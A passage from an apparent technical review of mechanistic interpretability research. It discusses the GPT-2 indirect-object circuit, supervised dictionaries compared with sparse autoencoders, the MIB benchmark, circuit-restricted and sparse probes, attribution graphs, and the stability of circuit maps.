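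1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write down where it was.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the final word, "to". They pick up this information from the second "John" and change the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to John.
3. Name-mover heads also act at "to". They attend to the name that is left, Mary, and copy it to the output.

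Previous-token heads and induction heads give the circuit a second way to detect that John is repeated. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the correct answer, and eight backup name movers take over if the regular ones fail. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about its position in the sentence. The position signal has the larger effect. Later work turned these two signals into features.

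The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when all other attention heads were disabled. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers was about as faithful, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and searched for the removals that made the two logit differences diverge most. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the full model has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks. The circuit also includes only attention heads, although the model fails at the task if all the MLP blocks after the first are disabled. It is therefore better evidence of what the 26 heads do than of everything else being irrelevant.

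### From a circuit map to three attributes

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, asked whether SAEs find the right features. Nobody has a list of the right features for a language model, so they derived one from the circuit. They used the circuit to decide where to look (the queries, keys, values and outputs of its 26 heads) and which features to expect there. They described every prompt by three attributes: the indirect object, the subject, and the order (whether the indirect object is the first or second name).

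Their hypothesis was that an activation is roughly the average activation ā plus one vector for each attribute:

a ≈ ā + u(indirect object = Mary) + u(subject = John) + u(order = indirect object first).

With 216 names, this makes 434 features, three of which are active at a time. Unlike the entries of an SAE's dictionary, each feature is labeled before the fitting starts and is either on or off.

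The simplest way to find the vector for Mary is to average the activations over all prompts in which Mary is the indirect object, then subtract ā. Makelov and colleagues call the result a mean dictionary. They used it for most of their experiments because their prompts combine the three attributes independently. If Mary came first more often than other names, the average for Mary would include part of the effect of order. For such cases they recommend a dictionary fitted by least squares.

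### The least-squares dictionary, step by step

The least-squares dictionary consists of the vectors that minimise the average squared error over N prompts,

(1/N) Σₖ ‖ (aₖ − ā) − Σᵢ uᵢ(k) ‖²,

where uᵢ(k) is the vector for the value that attribute i takes in prompt k. Each entry of the activation can be fitted separately, so one entry is enough for an example. Take six prompts that differ in two attributes, with an average activation of 10:

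| Number of prompts | Indirect object | Order | Activation | Activation − 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mary | first | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | Mary | second | 7 | −3 |
| 1 | Anna | first | 13 | 3 |
| 2 | Anna | second | 1 | −9 |

Adding a constant to both name features and subtracting it from both order features would leave every reconstruction unchanged. To settle this, let each pair sum to zero: x for Mary and −x for Anna, y for "first" and −y for "second". The total squared error is then

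E = 4(9 − x − y)² + 2(3 + x − y)².

At the minimum both derivatives are zero. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives 12x + 4y = 60, and the derivative with respect to y gives 4x + 12y = 84. Rearranged, these are

x = 5 − y/3 and y = 7 − x/3,

and the solution is x = 3, y = 6.

The 5 and the 7 are the values in the mean dictionary. Mary's prompts average 15, which is 5 above the overall mean, but part of that excess arises because Mary comes first in two of her three prompts. The term y/3 removes that part. In general, each least-squares feature is the average of its prompts' activations after subtracting all the other features. If the four kinds of prompt were equally common, the correction would be zero and the two dictionaries would match.

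For the full problem, let A hold one centred activation per row, and let C have a row for each prompt and a column for each attribute value, with a 1 where the prompt has that value and a 0 elsewhere. The solution is U = (CᵀC)⁺CᵀA. Constants can be shifted between attributes without changing the fit, so the solution uses the pseudo-inverse ⁺, which gives the features with the smallest norm.

Editing an activation means subtracting the old feature and adding the new one. Changing Mary to Anna in the first row gives 19 − 3 + (−3) = 13, which is the activation for Anna in the same order. The mean dictionary gives 19 − 5 + (−5) = 9, because it also removes some of the effect of order.

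This construction is unlikely to produce convincing features from arbitrary labels. If someone assigned attribute values to prompts at random, the average activation for each value would approach the overall average as the number of prompts grew, and the features would shrink to zero. Makelov and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, a mean dictionary has nonzero features for an attribute only if a linear probe can predict that attribute better than a constant guess. With fully scrambled attributes, the dictionary would therefore reconstruct every activation as the overall average and fail any test of control. The pathway networks lacked this safeguard because training could adapt their weights to random pathways.

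### How well the three attributes work

Makelov and colleagues computed the dictionary from 20,000 prompts and tested it on 5,000 others, built on a different sentence template. In one test they replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and checked whether the model could still do the task. In another they subtracted the reconstructions from the activations, which should hurt performance as much as replacing the activations with their average. The dictionary did well on both tests.

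To test control, they swapped a single feature, as in the Mary and Anna example, at all the heads of one class together. For comparison, they patched in the activations from a real prompt with the new name or order. The two interventions led to the same next token more than 80% of the time for every attribute and class of heads they tried. This result is least informative for the subject's name, where making no intervention often agreed with the real patch almost as well.

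Because queries and keys are both sums of dictionary features, a head's attention score breaks down into products of feature pairs. Most of these products were close to zero, and the large ones mostly matched the description by Wang and colleagues. An exception was head 0 in layer 10, one of the three name movers. It suppressed attention to both names and relied on order alone to tell them apart. The other two name movers do not suppress attention to the indirect object.

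### What sparse autoencoders found instead

Makelov and colleagues trained two kinds of SAE at the same places, one on the task's own prompts and one on general web text. The SAEs' features had no names, so for each prompt a search procedure picked which features to remove and add to get as close as possible to the target activation. This test is generous because the procedure has access to the target and can pick different features for each prompt.

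SAEs trained on the task could change the order with two to six features, but could change the indirect object only slightly. SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more features for a clear effect. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the task with dictionary directions frozen at random values. These did much worse than the ordinary task SAEs but about as well as the web-text ones. The frozen SAEs had the advantage of seeing task prompts in training, and none of the SAEs was exhaustively tuned. Still, this is a poor result for the web-text SAEs, and it is consistent with the strong random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues.

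Many of the SAEs' features had a recognisable meaning, such as a particular name in a particular role, and these meanings agreed with the known functions of the heads. Deleting all features except those that closely matched a description often left most of the model's performance on the task intact. However, the SAEs' features differed from the three attributes in two ways.

Makelov and colleagues found that an SAE can miss something the network uses merely because something else in the same activation is a little larger, an effect called occlusion. The queries of head 0 in layer 10 contain the names of both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Across a wide range of settings, the SAEs often found a feature for every indirect object but never for more than 22 of the 216 subjects. The vectors for indirect objects are slightly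 longer in these queries, and when Makelov and colleagues shortened them, the SAEs found more subjects.

The other was over-splitting. Order has only two values, but the SAEs often spread it over ten or more features, each firing on a small group of prompts with nothing obvious in common. In a simulation with two clusters of activations, a randomly initialised SAE with enough features reached a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one feature per cluster. As with absorption, a dictionary that people find worse can have a lower training loss. One response is to train named slots on concept labels.

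### SAGE: the same test without a map

This approach needed a circuit that had taken a team of researchers to map, and separate SAEs for many parts of many heads. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, removed both requirements. Their method takes pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and estimates how much each connection between heads contributes to the difference in output:

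score = (e′ − e) · ½(g + g′),

where e and e′ are the signals along the connection for the two prompts, and g and g′ are the gradients of the logit difference with respect to that signal. After averaging over 250 pairs, the places with the highest scores are where the attribute probably matters. A further check discards groups of connections whose removal has little effect. SAGE then computes a supervised dictionary at these places, with a fitted strength for each feature, since not every attribute is simply on or off.

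To avoid training an SAE for each head, SAGE uses existing SAEs for the residual stream, the running total to which every head and MLP block adds its output. For a given head, it selects the active SAE features that point in a similar direction to the head's output, then refits their strengths by least squares.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 on both reconstruction tests, and over 90% of its edits succeeded. Edits using two public SAEs, which have about 32,000 and 128,000 features, mostly failed to change the subject or the order, even when they used 16 features.

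Venhoff and colleagues also tested an induction task, in which the model has to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M and Gemma-2-2B, which has roughly 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 on reconstruction, and over 80% of their edits succeeded. In the group of edits on Gemma where SAEs did best, SAE edits using 16 features succeeded 40–50% of the time. With edits using two features, the success rate was 25% for an SAE with a dictionary of 65,000 features and about 5% for one with 16,000, so larger dictionaries came closer to the human attributes. SAGE finds the places automatically, but a researcher still has to supply the attributes.

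### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

These results are from 2024 and cover two simple tasks. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on more tasks and models, up to Llama-3.1 8B. The indirect-object task appears in both of its tracks.

The circuit track tests methods that find circuits. For a circuit C in a network N, with m the logit difference and ∅ the network with everything disabled, faithfulness is

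f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Each method produces circuits of many sizes, and its score is the average distance of f from 1, so lower is better. One baseline is a randomised-prior control, which uses circuits of randomly chosen connections. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75. The best method overall, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, scored 0.03. It averages gradients over several steps between two prompts. On a harder set of school science questions in Llama, the gap was smaller, 0.74 against 0.22. Circuits found by intervention reproduce behaviour far better than random ones, though different analyses may not agree on the exact circuit.

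The variable track tests whether a method can find where a network stores a specified quantity. Researchers write a causal model, a small diagram of the steps they think the network takes. For addition, one step might be carrying the one. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and in 30 + 47 it is 0. If a method has found the carry, copying the features it identified from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the output the causal model predicts.

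The supervised method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses the causal model to learn new directions in activation space. The other methods use the causal model only to select from existing units: neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or SAE features. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation. The table shows averages over layers.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
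|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, science questions, Gemma-2 | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| Position of the answer, colour questions, Gemma-2 | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Continent of a city, Llama-3.1 | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| Carry in addition, Llama-3.1 | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |

DAS usually scored highest, and SAE features did no better than plain neurons. In the best layer for the colour questions in Gemma, SAE features scored 65, while swapping the whole activation scored 77. DAS's lead is unsurprising, since it was the only method that learned its directions from the causal model. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer because both had the same help with selection.

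DAS did not find every variable that researchers proposed, scoring 31 for the carry in Gemma, no better than chance. Gemma processes numbers one digit at a time, so it may not compute a carry in the expected way, or it may store the carry in a form that no set of linear directions captures. The failure suggests that high scores elsewhere are not just a result of the method's flexibility.

For the indirect-object task, Mueller and colleagues used the circuit map to limit their search to the four S-inhibition heads, where they tried to separate the name signal from the position signal. They measured the squared error in predicting the logit difference. For the name signal, DAS had an error of 2.08, compared with 2.35 for neurons and 2.82 for whole heads. For the position signal, the errors were closer together (2.20, 2.22 and 2.45). The results supported the map's description of the two signals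 as separable.

A community competition later in 2025 used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods improved results, as did dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Dropping those connections lowered the GPT-2 score to 0.02, but did worse than plain edge attribution patching on the colour questions in Llama (0.45 against 0.09). In the variable track, one team made significant gains with non-linear features, which is some evidence against the assumption that attributes simply add up.

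Known circuits can also serve as training data. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph network on small transformers whose circuits were known by construction, then used it to predict the circuits in 16 unseen cases. The median AUROC was 0.946, or 0.926 when the graph network could not pass information between connections. A method they fitted to each case separately, without known circuits, reached 0.950, so learning from other circuits did not yet give better predictions.

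### Who chose the attributes?

In all the work on dictionaries, people decided what counts as a correct feature. Makelov and colleagues raise this objection to their own evaluation, which uses three attributes that are obvious to a human reader and might penalize an SAE for describing the same activations in another way that is just as good. The SAE could have one feature for male names and one for female names, with small corrections for each name. Or it could describe each name by several features shared with other names, which is roughly what their SAEs seemed to do. Changing a name would then take several edits instead of one.

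They reply that the choice of attributes had to pass tests. Edits based on the three attributes change the model's behaviour as changing the prompt would, and other natural choices did not do better. One alternative, which describes each prompt by its first, second and third names, contains exactly the same information but approximated the model's behaviour poorly. A prior can therefore describe every prompt correctly and still be wrong about the network. The alternative probably did poorly because the model's behaviour depends on whether the third name repeats the first or the second, which a sum of one vector per name cannot express.

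But passing the tests does not make the three attributes unique. Makelov and colleagues also tried two combined attributes, indirect object with order and subject with order, and got almost identical reconstructions, so the choice between these two descriptions matters little. The dictionary with overlapping name features is a more serious alternative, because interventions on whole names might not distinguish it from theirs. Makelov and colleagues argue on practical grounds that people will want to change the indirect object, so a dictionary that makes this easy is more useful. That justifies the yardstick as a measure of control, but does not show which features the network uses.

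The three attributes may also leave out something relevant, such as the object being given. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 indirect-object prompts and counted a success only if the next word was the correct name. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which John gives Mary "the keys", but on only 19 of the 255 with other objects, plausibly because "the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car". If so, the circuit may still give Mary a higher logit than John, and the logit difference would not show the failure because it compares only the two names.

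Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected an SAE feature that a public catalogue labels "cryptographic keys", which fired strongly on the failed prompts. Removing it did not help, as accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. When they generated new prompts with five random seeds, "keys" still had failure rates of 75% to 93%, but this feature was the strongest correlate of failure in only one of the five runs.

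## Probes restricted to the components of a circuit

A probe may read information that plays no part in the behaviour, as with the "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2. One remedy would be to let the probe read only the components of a circuit, since these have at least passed an intervention test. Researchers can train probes on components inside and outside the circuit to check whether this restriction makes a probe more accurate or more informative about the network.

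### Inside and outside the circuit

For this test, van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, chose a transformer that performs symbolic regression, the task of finding an equation that fits a table of numbers. Its encoder, a stack of six layers, processes the numbers, and its decoder then writes the equation one symbol at a time. For each of eight operators, such as sine or addition, they searched for the attention heads and MLP blocks in the encoder that the model needs to write that operator. An evolutionary algorithm proposed sets of components C and kept improving the ones with the lowest value of

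F(C) = |C| + 100 Σ max(0, Tᵢ − Sᵢ(C)),

where |C| is the number of components, Sᵢ is a measure of performance with only C active, and Tᵢ is the required level. A shortfall of one percentage point therefore costs as much as one extra component.

The circuit a search finds depends on how researchers disable the other components and measure performance. Different choices produced 28 circuits, 13 of which passed all the tests for a correct circuit. One of these, a sine circuit, has 57 components. "sin" was among the model's top three predictions in every test case when everything else was disabled, and in none when only the circuit was disabled. The circuits contain 40–78% of the encoder's components, so a probe restricted to one circuit can still use many of them.

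For each circuit, van Breda and Acar chose ten components inside it and ten outside it. They trained a small nonlinear probe on each component, with ten random seeds, to predict whether an equation contains the circuit's operator. Chance accuracy is 0.50. Each range in the table covers all the circuits for one operator.

| Operator | Circuits | Accuracy inside | Accuracy outside | Lowest p-value |
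|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.90 | 0.208 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.189 |
| Power | 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.482 |
| Exponential | 2 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.186 |
| Logarithm | 5 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.015 |
| Sine | 5 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.565 |
| Cosine | 5 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.97 | 0.402 |
| Tangent | 5 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.061 |

Accuracy was higher inside the circuit in 17 of the 28 comparisons, lower in three and equal to two decimals in the other eight. The difference was significant only for two of the logarithm circuits (0.96 against 0.88 in both, with p = 0.015 and 0.029). Van Breda and Acar suggest that the logarithm stands out because its circuit is smaller and more isolated. But 28 tests at the 5% level should produce one or two significant results by chance, so even these two results are weak evidence. The logarithm is also the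 operator the model handles worst. The full model ranks it first in only 31% of the test cases, and one of the two circuits never does. That circuit still counted as correct because it was scored on logits.

With only ten components in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. It also tested components one at a time, so it does not show how a probe on a whole circuit would compare with one on a random set of the same size. It does show that a researcher could not have found these circuits by looking for high probe accuracy, because probes on components outside them had average accuracies between 0.88 and 0.98.

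### Why readable information may go unused

The 57-component sine circuit shows that information can be present in a model's components without being necessary for its output. Probes on components outside the circuit detected with 93% accuracy whether an equation contained a sine. Yet disabling all of those components left the model's top-three accuracy unchanged and lowered the share of correct first guesses only from 73% to 70%. They are not a full backup either, since they could not produce the sine once the circuit was disabled. Whether an equation contains a sine is a property of the input, so any component that processes the input may carry traces of it.

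A little algebra explains why the probe cannot detect the difference. Suppose a later component reads an activation h through a weight vector r, so that it receives r·h. If the property lies along the direction w, then strengthening it by δ changes h by δw, and the later component's input by

δ(r·w).

This change is zero when w = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1). The probe can then decode the property perfectly even though the later component receives the same input whether or not the property is present. Nothing in the probe's training data depends on r, so higher accuracy cannot show whether the property affects the later component's input.

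Restricting a probe to a circuit helps only partly. The interventions show that the network relies on a component, but a component can carry several signals. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2, for example, carry both name and position information. A probe might therefore read a signal unrelated to the component's role in the circuit. To rule this out, researchers have to intervene on the probe's direction.

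### Sparse probing and SAE features

Most behaviours have no circuit map, but sparse probing can still restrict a probe by limiting how many units it reads. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for neurons in language models, using linear probes with at most k nonzero weights. Even for k = 3, a layer of 2,000 neurons has 1.3 billion combinations, too many to test one by one. One of the paper's methods therefore starts with the neurons whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then repeatedly retrains the probe and drops the neurons with the smallest weights.

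Gurnee and colleagues searched for more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some searches led to a single neuron, such as one that fires on French text. To check that the model uses this neuron, they fixed it at zero. In the smallest model, this raised the prediction loss on French by 8% and had little effect on other languages. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%.

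A probe can also score well when its neuron is mislabeled. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found). Across a larger sample of text, titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations, and most of the others were on section headings. The probe's data set had contained too few headings to affect the score much.

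SAE features seem better suited to sparse probing than neurons, since each is meant to represent one concept. If they do, a probe on a few features should need less data and be less sensitive to noise. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 binary classification tasks, mostly with the model Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including plain logistic regression.

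With many methods and many data sets, some SAE probe is bound to win somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the best method for each task on validation data and tested it on new data, with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes made average performance slightly worse.

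They also tested conditions in which a good prior ought to matter more. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these settings. On eight data sets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, the probes often did worse than logistic regression.

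One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", which a single SAE feature did almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the feature's AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase. The feature's label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad, and a probe that relied on it had the same error.

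An advantage of SAE probes is that people can inspect their features. In a data set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one feature often fired on ungrammatical sentences labelled "grammatical", which suggested that the labels were wrong. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also flagged such sentences. The SAE feature was better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but their overall accuracy on the corrected labels was about the same, so the feature must have been worse on the rest.

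Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why earlier work had found a small advantage for SAE probes on a single data set. The earlier work used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas their own probes read only the last token. When they switched to the highest value on 60 of their data sets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also let the raw-activation probes use the whole text, by learning how to weight the tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from comparing a method that reads the whole text with one that reads a single token.

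These results are for the SAEs available at the time, and newer designs did slightly but not significantly better. Even a perfect list of the model's features might help a probe very little, because logistic regression already finds a good direction without one. The results agree with those of Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly random SAEs were nearly as good for sparse probing as trained ones. Neither known circuits nor SAE features have reliably made probes more accurate.

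### From a probe back to a circuit

A researcher who already has an accurate probe can instead start from the probe and trace where its signal comes from. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called concept-targeted attribution. It adapts the attribution graph, a diagram of the features that raised a chosen number and of how they influenced one another. That number is normally the logit of the next token, but Palit and colleagues use the probe's score, because a graph for the next token may leave out a concept the model has recognised. For example, a model can recognise a toxic quotation and still continue with a harmless word.

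They take the probe's direction from the difference between two averages,

w = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of examples with and without the concept. The score of a prompt is w·h. They compute it at every layer and trace it from what they call the belief point, the layer where the average score of positive examples rises most in a single step. The most accurate layer may come later and merely carry the information forward.

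To find the features, they replace the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts the output of the MLP blocks and lets a feature from one layer contribute to the output of later layers. They hold attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed at their values for the prompt, so every influence is a simple product. If a feature has strength 3 and adds the vector d to the activation per unit of strength, it contributes 3(w·d) to the score, which is 1.5 when w·d = 0.5. The same calculation gives the influence of one feature on another.

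Palit and colleagues applied the method to probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B. The graphs suggest that several of the probes detect something narrower than their names imply. The toxicity score depends largely on two first-layer features that fire on swear words and on insults about mental capacity. The training data paired each toxic sentence with a polite version of the same content, so the probe could not rely on topic but could still rely on vocabulary. In the reasoning graphs, a feature that fires on comparisons such as "formal or casual" appeared for 71 prompts but for none of the simple recall questions, so this probe may partly detect a question format. These problems were not apparent from accuracy alone, which was 90% for toxicity and 88% for reasoning.

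### Removing the features behind a probe

To test the graphs, Palit and colleagues made two graphs for each prompt, one for the probe's score and one for the next token. They removed the features that appeared only in the probe graph, only in the next-token graph, or in both. Each percentage in the table is the share of prompts for which the most likely next token changed.

| Concept | Original score | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
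|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

They conclude that a model uses separate circuits to represent a concept and to choose its next word. But the last column shows that the separation is far from complete. For every concept except sentiment, removing the shared features changed the probe's score more than removing the probe-only features did.

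Some of the pattern also follows from how they chose the features. A feature ends up in only one graph because its estimated effect on the other target is small. The experiment confirms that these estimates hold when the features are removed, which was uncertain because the estimates treat attention as fixed. But the token-only sets contain roughly 300 to 540 features, and removing that many features of any kind might change the next token. Removing random sets of the same size would show how much of the effect is specific to the token-only features.

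Removing the probe-only features for toxicity lowered the score by 60% without changing the next token for any prompt. The information might still affect later words, which this test did not cover.

The results for a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, were less clear. Removing token-only features again changed the next token every time. But the truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, and removing its 11 features did not change its score. For sentiment, removing the probe-only features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as a reduction in magnitude, although the new score is about five times as far from zero.

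### What the shape of the graph predicts

Palit and colleagues also tested whether a graph's structure predicts the probe's accuracy. For each concept and layer, they averaged 35 properties over the graphs of 100 prompts, such as the number of connections and the degree to which a few features dominate. They then used a regression model to predict the probe's accuracy at that layer from these averages. On held-out cases, the predicted and actual accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.91, and the model explained 84% of the variance. Accurate probes tended to have denser graphs with stronger connections, in which a few features had most of the influence. For truthfulness, only density clearly separated the layers where the probe was accurate from those where it was not.

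These figures may be too favourable. The held-out cases were individual layers, so the regression could learn from the layers on either side, where both the graph and the accuracy are usually similar. Depth alone predicted accuracy with a correlation of 0.08, which rose to 0.59 when each concept's average accuracy was subtracted. The graph properties still did better, at 0.93. Training on the other concepts and predicting a new one is a harder test. In Gemma, this gave correlations of 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning, which similarity between neighbouring layers cannot explain. In Llama, the correlations for new concepts ranged from −0.74 to 0.48. Graph structure may therefore help identify good probes in some models but not others.

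Graphs for different prompts shared a core set of features, but most of their features differed. The features that best predicted a probe's score appeared in 6 to 21 times as many graphs as a random feature. Some of this difference comes from choosing features by how well they predict the score, because a feature that appears in only one or two of 100 graphs can hardly be a good predictor. A feature can also be common without representing the probe's concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 graphs but fired almost equally on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects film reviews in general.

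The graphs also changed little from layer to layer. From the early middle layers onwards, neighbouring graphs shared about 90% of their features. Some of this overlap is expected, because the graph for a layer also includes features from all earlier layers. The overlap does not measure how well whole circuits survive a change in the analysis.

### Grouping features with a list of concepts

An experienced researcher needs about two hours to interpret an attribution graph, which may have more than 600 features. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) uses a list of concepts to speed this up. Its "probes" are test prompts, not trained classifiers. For a prompt about the capital of Texas, a language model proposes relevant concepts and a person reviews them. The language model then writes new prompts that keep the sentence structure but vary the content, for example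 by asking about California, and the software records how each influential feature responds.

Fixed rules turn the responses into groups. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the test prompts gets that word as its name. One that usually peaks on a function word such as "is", from the seventh layer onwards, becomes a "say" feature, named after the word it seems to promote, as in "Say (Austin)". The rules identify relationship features by how widely their activation spreads, using

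sparsity = (peak − mean) / peak.

A feature with a peak of 10 and a mean of 2 has a sparsity of 0.8. If the mean were 6, the sparsity would be 0.4, below the limit of 0.45 for a relationship feature.

Birardi reports two scores for the simplified graphs, averaged over five prompts. Replacement, the share of the influence from input to output that passes through the selected features, was 0.54, compared with 0.70 for the full graphs. Completeness, the share of the influence arriving at each node that comes from selected features or input words, was 0.83, compared with 0.90. These scores depend on which features the method keeps and hardly at all on how it groups them, so they provide no evidence for the list of concepts.

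Birardi evaluated the groups by comparing them with two kinds of geometric clustering on a prompt about Michael Jordan. One clustered features by the cosine similarity of their activations, and the other by layer and influence.

| Measure | Concept groups | Cosine clusters | Layer clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features peak on the same token | 0.425 | 0.183 | 0.301 |
| Similar activation patterns | 0.762 | 0.130 | 0.415 |
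| Compact, well-separated groups (silhouette) | 0.124 | −0.386 | 0.707 |

The concept groups behaved more consistently than the layer clusters but were less compact. But the rules form groups partly by peak token, so the groups are almost guaranteed to score highly on shared peak tokens. The comparison also covers only one prompt and has no significance tests, and Birardi tuned the methods on circuits included in the evaluation. A better control would apply the same rules to test prompts about unrelated concepts. If the resulting groups were just as consistent, the consistency would be due to the rules rather than the concepts.

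Birardi's method can only name a feature with a word from the test prompts, so its names are open to the objection that applies to any fixed vocabulary. The method named one feature "(texas) related", while a public catalogue had automatically labelled it "AssemblyCulture". To support the new name, Birardi points to the text that activates the feature most, a Texas government document that mentions both Texas and Austin. A feature for the language of legislatures might well fire on the same document.

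Some evidence suggests that the features have a stable role, even if their names do not. When Birardi replaced Dallas with Oakland in a prompt about state capitals, 25 of 39 features behaved the same way. These were mostly in early layers (average layer 6.3), while the rest were in later layers (average layer 16.4) and mostly promoted a particular answer. All of this evidence is correlational because Birardi had not yet carried out the planned interventions. The method also depends on the language of its test prompts. With English test prompts, it found no valid groups for the French prompt "le contraire de 'petit' est".

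## How stable circuit maps are

Van Breda and Acar found 28 circuits for eight operators because the map changed with their search and scoring methods. A circuit can guide a probe only if another search for the same behaviour would produce much the same map. Researchers have repeated such searches many times on language models, and the list of edges usually changes a lot. They disagree about whether the mechanism changes too.

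### Edge attribution with integrated gradients

Several of these studies use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the best overall method in the circuit track of MIB. It works on pairs of prompts, an original and a corrupted version with a different answer, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". The score of the edge from component u to component v takes three steps:

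1. Run the model on both prompts and record the difference in u's output, a − a′.
2. Move the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in m small steps. At each step k, compute the gradient gₖ, which measures how strongly v's input affects the logit difference.
3. Multiply the difference in output by the average gradient:

s(u→v) = (a − a′) · (1/m) Σₖ gₖ.

Suppose u's output rises by 2, and the gradients over three steps are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. The average gradient is 0.2, so the score is 0.4. Plain edge attribution patching uses only the gradient at one end, so it would give 0.2. The method then averages each edge's score over all pairs and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. Because of this last step, a small fluctuation in a score can change which edges are in the circuit.

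### What changes the map

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. When they paraphrased the prompts, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.80. When they resampled the original prompts with replacement, which only changes how often each prompt occurs, the average fell to 0.56. Two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 89 edges at the first level of overlap and 72 at the second. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

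Better approximations would not remove all of this variation. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, without gradients, the standard deviation of an edge's importance across prompts was often about half its average. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Some of the least stable circuits also reproduced the model's output poorly. In the instruction-tuned Llama, changing the settings could reduce the overlap with a typical circuit to below 0.1. But the circuits for the indirect-object task had only 3 to 12 edges, and their output differed from the model's on at least 69% of inputs. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes circuits found with related methods as highly stable under resampling. Its software scores whole components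 or neurons, which may well be more stable than edges.

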